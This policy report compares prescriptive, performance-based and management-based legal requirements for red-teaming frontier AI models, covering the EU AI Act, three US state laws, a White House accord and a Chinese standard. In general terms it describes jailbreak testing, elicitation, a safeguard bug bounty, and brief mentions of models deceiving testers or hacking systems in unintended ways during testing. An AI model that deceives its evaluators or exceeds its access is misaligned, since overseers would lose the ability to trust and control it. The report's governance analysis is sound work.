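# Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based requirements for red-teaming frontier AI models

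## What is red-teaming, and in what ways can a law require it?

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to bring out dangerous capabilities in an AI model or get around the safeguards meant to stop it from causing harm. Governments are beginning to require the companies that build the most capable models to do this testing. A law can specify how developers must run the tests, set a result that the model must reach, or require each developer to plan its own testing and be accountable for the plan. Building, workplace and food regulators have used all three approaches for decades, and their experience offers some guide to what a red-teaming law can achieve.

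Frontier models are those at or near the limit of current general capability, a boundary that moves as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, describes frontier AI as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. A law needs a more precise definition than that, and the definition varies from law to law.

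An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming is the adversarial kind. In its taxonomy of biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks and controlled studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, that a developer can repeat on the next model. In a controlled study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another with existing tools such as internet search, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helped. In a red-team exercise, the tester reads each answer and adapts the next attack to it. This makes red-teaming good at finding problems that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark, but it also makes the exercise hard to repeat exactly.

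The term came to AI from the military and cybersecurity, and its official meaning has at times been loose. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order described this work as "most often" done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, so a test could meet the definition without any adversarial attack, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out. The core of the definition survives in the *artificial intelligence red-teaming* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, where drafters of new laws may well find it.

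In practice, red-teaming has become narrower than the term suggests. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers look mostly for flaws in the model itself and neglect how models, users and surroundings interact. This neglect matters more with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or a file store. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while leaking data through one of its tools, so a tester who reads only the text would pass it.

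### Capabilities and safeguards

A red team might test what a model can do with its safeguards off, or how well those safeguards resist attack. Safeguards include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and filters that block such requests. A law can easily fail to distinguish the two kinds of testing, because both are called red-teaming.

A red-teaming finding about safeguards may not apply to every product built on the same model. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two products share an underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. A finding about the model's underlying ability in biology applies to both products, but a finding about safeguards applies to only one.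 For this reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major form in which they offer a model.

Developers can also change a model's safeguards while it is still on sale, which makes earlier safeguard tests out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but that it still barred dual-use work such as virology.

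A capability test shows how much protection a model needs by measuring it against capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires further protection. A safeguard test shows whether that protection works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports separately that the model reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability and that it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) better than its predecessor did. Executive Order 14110 made the same distinction, since a model with dangerous abilities met its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" even if the developer supplied it with safeguards.

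### From threat scenario to decision

To test whether a developer's new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a red team starts from a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and which part of the work the model might help with. The Frontier Model Forum divides a biological attack into steps, from the first idea through design, acquisition and production to release, and a red team may test the model on one or more of them.

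The developer then picks the testers. Biologists can tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory, jailbreak specialists are better at getting the model to give that answer, and automated attackers can make far more attempts than either. Next, the developer decides what access to give them. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards.

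Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, more tools, more computing time and more attempts. A poor result after weak elicitation may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's abilities. Small differences in set-up also affect results. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic got better results on its own chat site, where standing safety instructions precede every conversation.

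Before a red-teaming exercise can be scored, someone must decide what counts as a success. SC Media reported that a public bug bounty, which rewarded outsiders for finding flaws in Claude Fable's cyber safeguards, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across the whole range of forbidden requests, but they found two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. SC Media also reported that the security firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with a different Anthropic model behind Fable's safeguards, and failed. The bounty's success rate of 0.002 per cent carries little information, because a single universal jailbreak would have outweighed all the failures and many of the attempts were presumably poor.

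A red-teaming report should let readers reconstruct the choices made in the test. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that this is because an evaluation result describes one configuration of a system under one procedure, and changing either can alter the measured performance. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard, at first for chemical and biological benchmarks, under which developers would disclose what a test covered, how they ran it and how the result informed their decisions.

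The exercise ends in a decision, which according to NTI is usually to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change the release plans. Many developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out in advance which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a test is positive.

### Three kinds of rule

The kinds of rule differ in how much the law decides about these points, from the scenario to the consequences of a bad result, and how much it leaves to the developer.

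The standard account of where regulation can intervene is *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which divides an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output. Output includes both the products the organisation sells and its social output, meaning the good and harm it does to others. All regulation ultimately aims to change social output, but it can intervene at any stage.

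A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, intervenes at the acting stage and specifies the equipment or steps a firm must use. A performance-based rule intervenes at the output stage. It specifies a result the firm must reach or avoid and lets the firm choose the method. A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage and requires the firm to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, monitor whether the controls work and correct them when they fail. Some management-based rules also require a regulator's approval of the plan or an outside audit. For example, the food safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe require a meat plant to find the points in its process where it can control contamination, but let the plant choose the limit at each point.

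The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, published a study of high-hazard industries in 2018. Its chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules into a four-cell grid, according to whether they command a means or an end, and whether they target one contributor to the problem (micro) or direct the firm's attention to the ultimate problem (macro).

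| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a certain type of valve. *Prescriptive* | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time. *Performance-based* |
| Macro | Analyse threats and run a safety management programme. *Management-based* | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. *General duty or liability* |

Three of the cells match Coglianese and Lazer's three kinds. The fourth, macro-ends, covers general duties and liability for harm. An AI law of this kind might make a developer pay if someone used its model in a biological attack. This could well lead the developer to red-team, but would not require it. The National Academies warn that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm can be catastrophic.

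The everyday labels are less reliable than the grid. Some regulators use "performance-based" for rules that require a management programme but no particular result, so the National Academies list the term in two cells. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation of the study to US pipeline regulators, Coglianese (2019) called such labelling inconsistent and misleading. "Prescriptive" is also ambiguous, since a management-based rule prescribes how a firm must manage itself. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 paper on AI, Coglianese and Crum use the grid to clarify an even looser term. They interpret the "guardrails" that politicians call for as micro-means or micro-ends rules, while the "leashes" they prefer are macro-means rules.

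A duty to publish red-teaming results can fall in different parts of the grid, depending on its purpose. The National Academies treat disclosure as micro-means when it is meant to inform the public, and as macro-means when it is meant to make a firm confront its own contribution to the problem.

Red-teaming also fits the scheme a little awkwardly, because a test only produces knowledge, whereas a valve holds back gas. A law that said only "developers must red-team their models" would prescribe a step, but a developer could take it, find something alarming and release the model anyway. It therefore matters a great deal what else the law requires in connection with the test.

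### One duty in three versions

The clauses below all concern the same duty, to test a frontier model's safeguards against biological misuse. They are illustrations, and every number in them is invented. Version 1 is prescriptive:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must have twelve testers spend a total of 600 hours attacking the model's safeguards against biological misuse. At least six testers must hold a doctorate in microbiology or a related field. The testers must follow the protocol in the annex, which lists 40 methods of attack and how many times to try each. The developer must send the regulator a complete log.

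Version 2 is performance-based:

> A developer may release a frontier model only if its safeguards pass the following test. Ten testers, each with a life sciences degree and a year's experience attacking AI models, get 40 hours each with the model in the form intended for release. They may use any method. The safeguards pass if no tester gets correct and complete answers to more than two of the 20 questions on the regulator's confidential list.

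Version 3 is management-based:

> A developer of a frontier model must (a) analyse in writing who might try to use the model for biological harm, by what routes, and which safeguards would hinder them; (b) design and carry out a testing programme based on this analysis, giving reasons for the choice of testers, time and methods; (c) record each weakness found, the change made in response, and the results of retesting; and (d) revise the analysis and the programme every six months, and whenever the model, its safeguards or known attack methods change materially.

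| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the methods of attack | Regulator | Testers | Developer, with reasons |
| Result needed for release | None | No tester gets more than two answers | None stated |
| What an inspector checks | The log | The test result | The analysis, the records, and whether the tests follow from the analysis |

Under Version 1, a developer complies by completing the required hours of testing and submitting the log, even if a tester obtained a dangerous protocol from the model. The law would need another provision to forbid the model's release.

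Version 2 does forbid it, whether the developer spent a week or a year on its safeguards. But the public wants no attacker to succeed, and the clause uses a proxy for that, which is whether ten particular people fail in 40 hours. The clause is also partly prescriptive, because the law must specify who attacks and for how long before a pass mark has any meaning. Such mixtures are common. The National Academies mention rules that require protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire-resistance test (an end).

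Version 3 is close to what the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, recommends to developers. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they suffice, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Version 3 covers most of this but omits the first and last steps, so a developer could analyse, test, record and revise without ever having to say that its safeguards were adequate. A drafter could add both steps and still have a management-based rule, provided that the developer set and defended the standard.

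The three clauses would also have applied differently to the August change to Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. Versions 1 and 2 take effect at release, so neither would have required a new test when Anthropic relaxed the blocks. Paragraph (d) of Version 3 would have required the developer to revisit its analysis and its testing programme. This difference comes from the drafting rather than the kind of rule, since adding a sentence to Version 1 or Version 2 could require a new test after any material change to the safeguards.

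## What do laws and agreements now require of frontier developers?

Most laws and agreements now in place are less specific than the three clauses above. The European Union explicitly requires adversarial testing but leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. China's national standard does specify question counts and pass rates, but it covers chatbots and similar public services and mainly addresses unlawful or offensive output.

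### The European Union

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2025, is binding on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must also assess and mitigate such risks at EU level and promptly report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

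The article does not name any protocol, although the phrase "standardised protocols" sounds prescriptive. It also does not set the number of testers, the hours of testing or a result that would stop a release. It prescribes one step, adversarial testing, within a broader, management-based duty to assess and mitigate risk. A developer that ran no adversarial tests would plainly be in breach, but if it ran weak ones, the dispute would be about what counts as the state of the art.

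A developer that keeps a model in-house may still have these duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider that builds a model into its own AI system may count as having placed the model on the market. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The experts who chaired the drafting call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with the risks of frontier models, and the Commission notes that this chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers.

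Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers whether or not they sign the Code. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories first write a safety and security framework, then identify the systemic risks of each model. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, lists four that always need attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, signatories write scenarios of how the harm could occur and analyse the risk using model evaluations and other evidence.

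The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance. These criteria are the nearest thing in the Code to a pass mark, and Version 3 above had no equivalent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer must take corrective action immediately if the risk is unacceptable. Before release, it must also submit a report on the model covering the risk analysis, the safeguards and any external evaluations, and it must update the report as the risks change.

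The Code sets stricter requirements for the quality of tests than for their results. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer with a weak model could therefore justify a simpler test.

A separate standard covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them during the test. Possible measures include giving the model more computing time, better tools and prompts, or additional training for the task. If a plausible attacker could fine-tune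 the model, a few hours of chat prompting would fall well short of this standard.

The Code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions: the developer has shown that the model is comparably safe to another one, or it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise, and the developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with as few safety measures as possible. These provisions are fairly prescriptive, although much depends on what counts as reasonable efforts.

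METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a free template for a framework under the Code. The template has separate headings for the evaluation team's qualifications, its resources, the choice of tests and their rigour. The developer must still decide what to write under each heading, which is typical of a management-based rule.

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the Code's first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories still implementing it as acting in good faith, but that grace period has ended. Providers of models on the market before August 2025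 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, was the first US law of its kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Act requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and implement a "frontier AI framework". It focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

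The framework required by California law must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and, according to the digest in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, incorporates national and international standards. The law does not specifically require red-teaming, so a developer could meet this duty by describing an approach with little adversarial testing.

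However, a developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes, and the Act caps this at $1 million per violation. A developer must therefore keep a promise to carry out 500 hours of expert red-teaming. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to enforce, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

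Before releasing a new frontier model, large developers must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

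SB 53 is weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required annual audits. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

New York, like California, dropped a clause about results and settled on duties to plan and disclose. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, only after agreeing amendments with the legislature. Hochul objected in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original text prohibited deploying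 a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, dropped this prohibition and closely tracks the California law.

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. They must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. When Hochul announced the agreement in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

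New York differs from California most in its regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new office within the Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. In principle, the office could add more specific testing requirements to what is now a management-based law. How far it could go would depend on the Act's wording, and developers would presumably challenge any rule that seemed to set a pass mark.

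Illinois became the third state to adopt this model when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. Under the Illinois law, a developer's framework must cover catastrophic-risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of internal use, and the developer must update it every year, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

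The developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. This requirement might cover some changes made after release, but it is unclear whether it would have covered Anthropic's decision to loosen the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic could argue that it had changed a filter and not the model.

Illinois's main innovation is a compulsory annual compliance audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the first such requirement for frontier developers in state law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees this as a move from disclosure to verification, since earlier laws mostly rely on documents that developers produce themselves. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million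 in revenue in the preceding year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin on 1 January 2028. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for subsequent ones.

A compliance auditor checks whether a developer has done what the Act and the developer's own framework require, rather than testing the model again. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass with poor safeguards. The audit strengthens a management-based rule without making it performance-based.

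The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. A developer could commit several violations at once, but it would take at least a hundred to reach the EU maximum.

### Federal commitments in the United States

No federal statute requires frontier developers to red-team their models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

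The administration supported the order with a voluntary framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the president asking for its release. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the government's reviewers follow a fixed protocol, apply a threshold or examine the developer's own plan, and smaller companies cannot prepare for the review.

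Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole arrangement.

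This scheme is management-based and leaves the choice of tests entirely to the companies. One provision concerns results, however. Companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The provision followed several incidents in which models did so during testing. It resembles a general duty, the fourth cell in the National Academies' grid, because it identifies a harm to avoid without specifying a test or a margin of error.

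The accord creates no legal obligations, though it mentions the possibility of later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three commitments for 31 December 2026: forming an internal safety team, hiring an external auditor, and announcing a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to convene the board committee that reviews compliance.

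These dates fall about a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. But the December deadline is only for hiring an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline to finish, so a company could meet every deadline in the table without an outsider having tested anything.

### China

China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It replaced TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The two documents have the same main test figures.

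The standard applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, whether or not they develop a frontier model. Its central performance requirement is that at least 90 per cent of a model's output must be free of 31 listed safety risks. The provider tests this with a question bank, a collection of prompts that could lead the model to produce risky output. An appendix gives the reference method:

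| Part of the test | Minimum size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question bank for generated content | 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Not applicable |
| Manual check of answers | 1,000 questions, drawn at random | At least 90% acceptable |
| Automated check of answers | 1,000 questions, drawn at random | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | At least 95% refused |
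| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | At most 5% refused |

The tests in the last two rows check for opposite failures. A model that refused everything would pass the refusal test but fail the test for harmless questions. The harmless questions include some about China's political system, beliefs, culture and history, so a model cannot pass both tests by avoiding sensitive subjects.

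The standard also bars providers from collecting training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of the content in a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". The reference method for checking filtered data is to review at least 4,000 items by hand and at least a tenth of all the data by automated means. To pass, 96 per cent of the items checked by hand and 98 per cent of the data checked automatically must be acceptable. The appendix also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

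The 90 per cent requirement is performance-based, while the rules for the size, coverage and sampling of the question banks are prescriptive. Version 2 above has a similar mixture. The appendix calls for at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14, a total of 1,130. But the provider writes the questions, and can choose the topics of the remaining 870 and the difficulty of every question, so 90 per cent scores from two companies may not be comparable.

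This is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, but the reference method does not require testers to adapt each prompt to the previous response.

The standard also has management-based provisions. Providers must monitor inputs for malicious attacks, have an emergency plan, and establish a procedure for reassessing safety after an important model update. When customers use the service in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure, providers must also choose protective measures in proportion to the risk.

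The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended, and it contains no fines. Its force comes mainly from a requirement that providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion register with the authorities. According to its introduction, the standard supports this registration, as well as testing and evaluation. China's 2023 measures on generative AI allow regulators to order corrections or suspend a service. But according to an introductory note to the English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the intense competition and rapid release of models in China.

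### How far the contrast goes

The Western instruments are mostly management-based, while the Chinese standard's testing provisions are mostly prescriptive and performance-based. An inspector in China could count the questions in the test bank and calculate the pass rate. An inspector in Brussels would have to judge whether a developer's tests were good enough for the risks it had identified, and an auditor in Illinois would compare the developer's conduct with its own framework.

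Part of this difference comes from what the rules cover. The 31 risks listed in the Chinese standard include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy, but the list does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Testers can fairly easily sample a thousand answers and count the offensive ones, and a regulator may tolerate some failures. The EU and the American states are trying to prevent rare and very serious harms, for which a 10 per cent failure rate would be unacceptable. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that China would regulate catastrophic risks with pass rates, or that Western governments would avoid pass rates for ordinary chatbot content.

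The "management-based" label also covers duties that vary widely in strength. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and the Code adds standards for testers, access and elicitation. The state laws mainly require a developer to publish an approach and follow it. Their disclosure duties seem intended both to inform the public and to make developers confront their own risks, so they fall into two cells of the National Academies' grid.

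| Instrument | Testing required | Who chooses the method | Result required | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Key dates | Main kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Developer, within the state of the art | None specified | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 Aug 2025; enforcement from 2 Aug 2026 | Management-based, with one prescribed step |
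| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Evaluation for each systemic risk, usually with external evaluators | Developer, within standards for elicitation and access | Risk acceptable by the developer's own criteria | European Commission and external evaluators | None of its own; Article 55 applies | Published July 2025 | Management-based, with prescriptive details |
| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Developer | None specified | Attorney General | $1m per violation | 1 Jan 2026 | Management-based and disclosure |
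| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Developer, subject to future rules | None specified | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | $1m, then $3m | 1 Jan 2027 | Management-based and disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Developer | None specified | Independent auditor and Attorney General | $1m, then $3m | 1 Jan 2027; audits from 1 Jan 2028 | Management-based and disclosure, with an audit |
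| White House accord | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | Developer | No unintended hacking or access | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | None | 31 Dec 2026 and 31 Jan 2027 | Management-based, voluntary |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Question-bank tests of output and refusals | Standard sets size and coverage; provider writes the questions | 90% acceptable output; 95% and 5% refusal limits | Provider, regulators and third-party evaluators | None of its own; regulators can suspend a service | 1 Nov 2025 | Performance-based and prescriptive |

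## When should each kind of rule work?

Most Western rules for frontier developers are management-based. Whether that is the right choice depends on what a regulator can find out and at what cost. Coglianese and Lazer built their theory of regulation on this question.

### What a regulator can afford to know

Coglianese and Lazer assume that a government has already chosen its goal, such as fewer chemical accidents, and wants to reach it at the lowest total cost, counting both what firms spend to comply and what the government spends on research, monitoring and enforcement. If the government's work cost nothing, any kind of rule would work. Officials could write a technical rule in unlimited detail and update it for every invention, measure every harm exactly and tax it, or tell immediately whether a firm's plan was sound.

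This work is expensive, and a company usually knows better than a regulator how its own actions lead to harm. But it has little reason to share that knowledge or to spend money using it for the public's benefit. So the regulator needs a rule that draws on the company's knowledge without relying on its goodwill.

Which kind of rule can work depends on two conditions. The first is how cheaply the government can measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns instead of measuring them directly. The second is how similar firms are to one another and how little they change over time. If most firms operate in much the same way and their technology is stable, the government can work out a good method once and require everyone to use it.

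| | Firms alike and technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm cheap to measure | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
| Harm expensive to measure | Prescriptive | Management-based |

Where prescriptive and performance-based rules would both work, the performance-based rule is usually cheaper, because each firm can look for the least costly way to comply.

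Chemical accidents belong in the bottom right cell. They are too rare for a regulator to judge a plant by its accident count, and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely. The plants also range from oil refineries to public wastewater works, so no single method would suit them all.

Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules for this cell of the grid largely because the other two kinds are not feasible there, but they warn that the same conditions can make it hard for officials to tell what good management is. Their case studies mostly compare conditions before and after a rule took effect, without controlling for other causes, so the grid is supported more by reasoning than by evidence.

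### When firms will plan and when they will act

A management-based rule can require a firm to make a plan, to carry out whatever plan it makes, or both. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions by the firm: whether to plan, at a cost C, and then whether to carry out the plan. By planning, the firm learns M, its own net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Before planning, it has only an expected value, E(M), which takes into account anything the government might force it to do. The government can set an expected penalty P1 for not planning, and P2 for planning but not carrying out the plan.

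A firm that has planned will act if M is greater than −P2, meaning that any loss from acting is smaller than the penalty for doing nothing. It will plan in the first place if E(M) − C is greater than −P1. What the law must require depends on what the firm would do without any penalties:

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does acting on the plan pay? | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
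| Yes, E(M) > C | Yes, M > 0 | Nothing |
| No, E(M) < C | Yes, M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes, E(M) > C | No, M < 0 | Acting on the plan |
| No, E(M) < C | No, M < 0 | Both |

A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but it does not require them to carry out those plans. Even so, about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

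Requiring firms to act on what planning reveals, without requiring them to plan, can discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected gain before planning costs, E(M), is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning.

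Red-teaming creates the same temptation. Here planning includes searching for weaknesses, and acting means fixing them, restricting the model or delaying its release. A developer that must act on whatever it finds has a reason to search less hard, for example by putting less effort into elicitation. Coglianese and Lazer think most regulatory problems require mandates both to plan and to act. Testing for catastrophic risks probably does too, although developers have some commercial reasons to find flaws before their customers do.

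The penalty must also be large enough to matter. Suppose a red team finds a serious flaw, and fixing it would delay a release at a cost of $50 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not change a purely financial decision, even if the Attorney General were certain to find out. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million in the EU, which would change the decision if the developer put the chance of paying the full amount above one in six.

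On paper, California's SB 53 requires both planning and action. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this too weak. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it argues that a company could in effect say that it does almost nothing about a risk because it thinks the risk unimportant, and could drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy. If so, the law penalises a developer for breaking its plan but hardly at all for writing a poor one.

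### How specific a planning duty should be

The Massachusetts law requires firms to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate their options. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is far more detailed. It lists eight topics that a firm's operating procedures must cover, from the first start-up to equipment inspections, and requires refresher training at least every three years.

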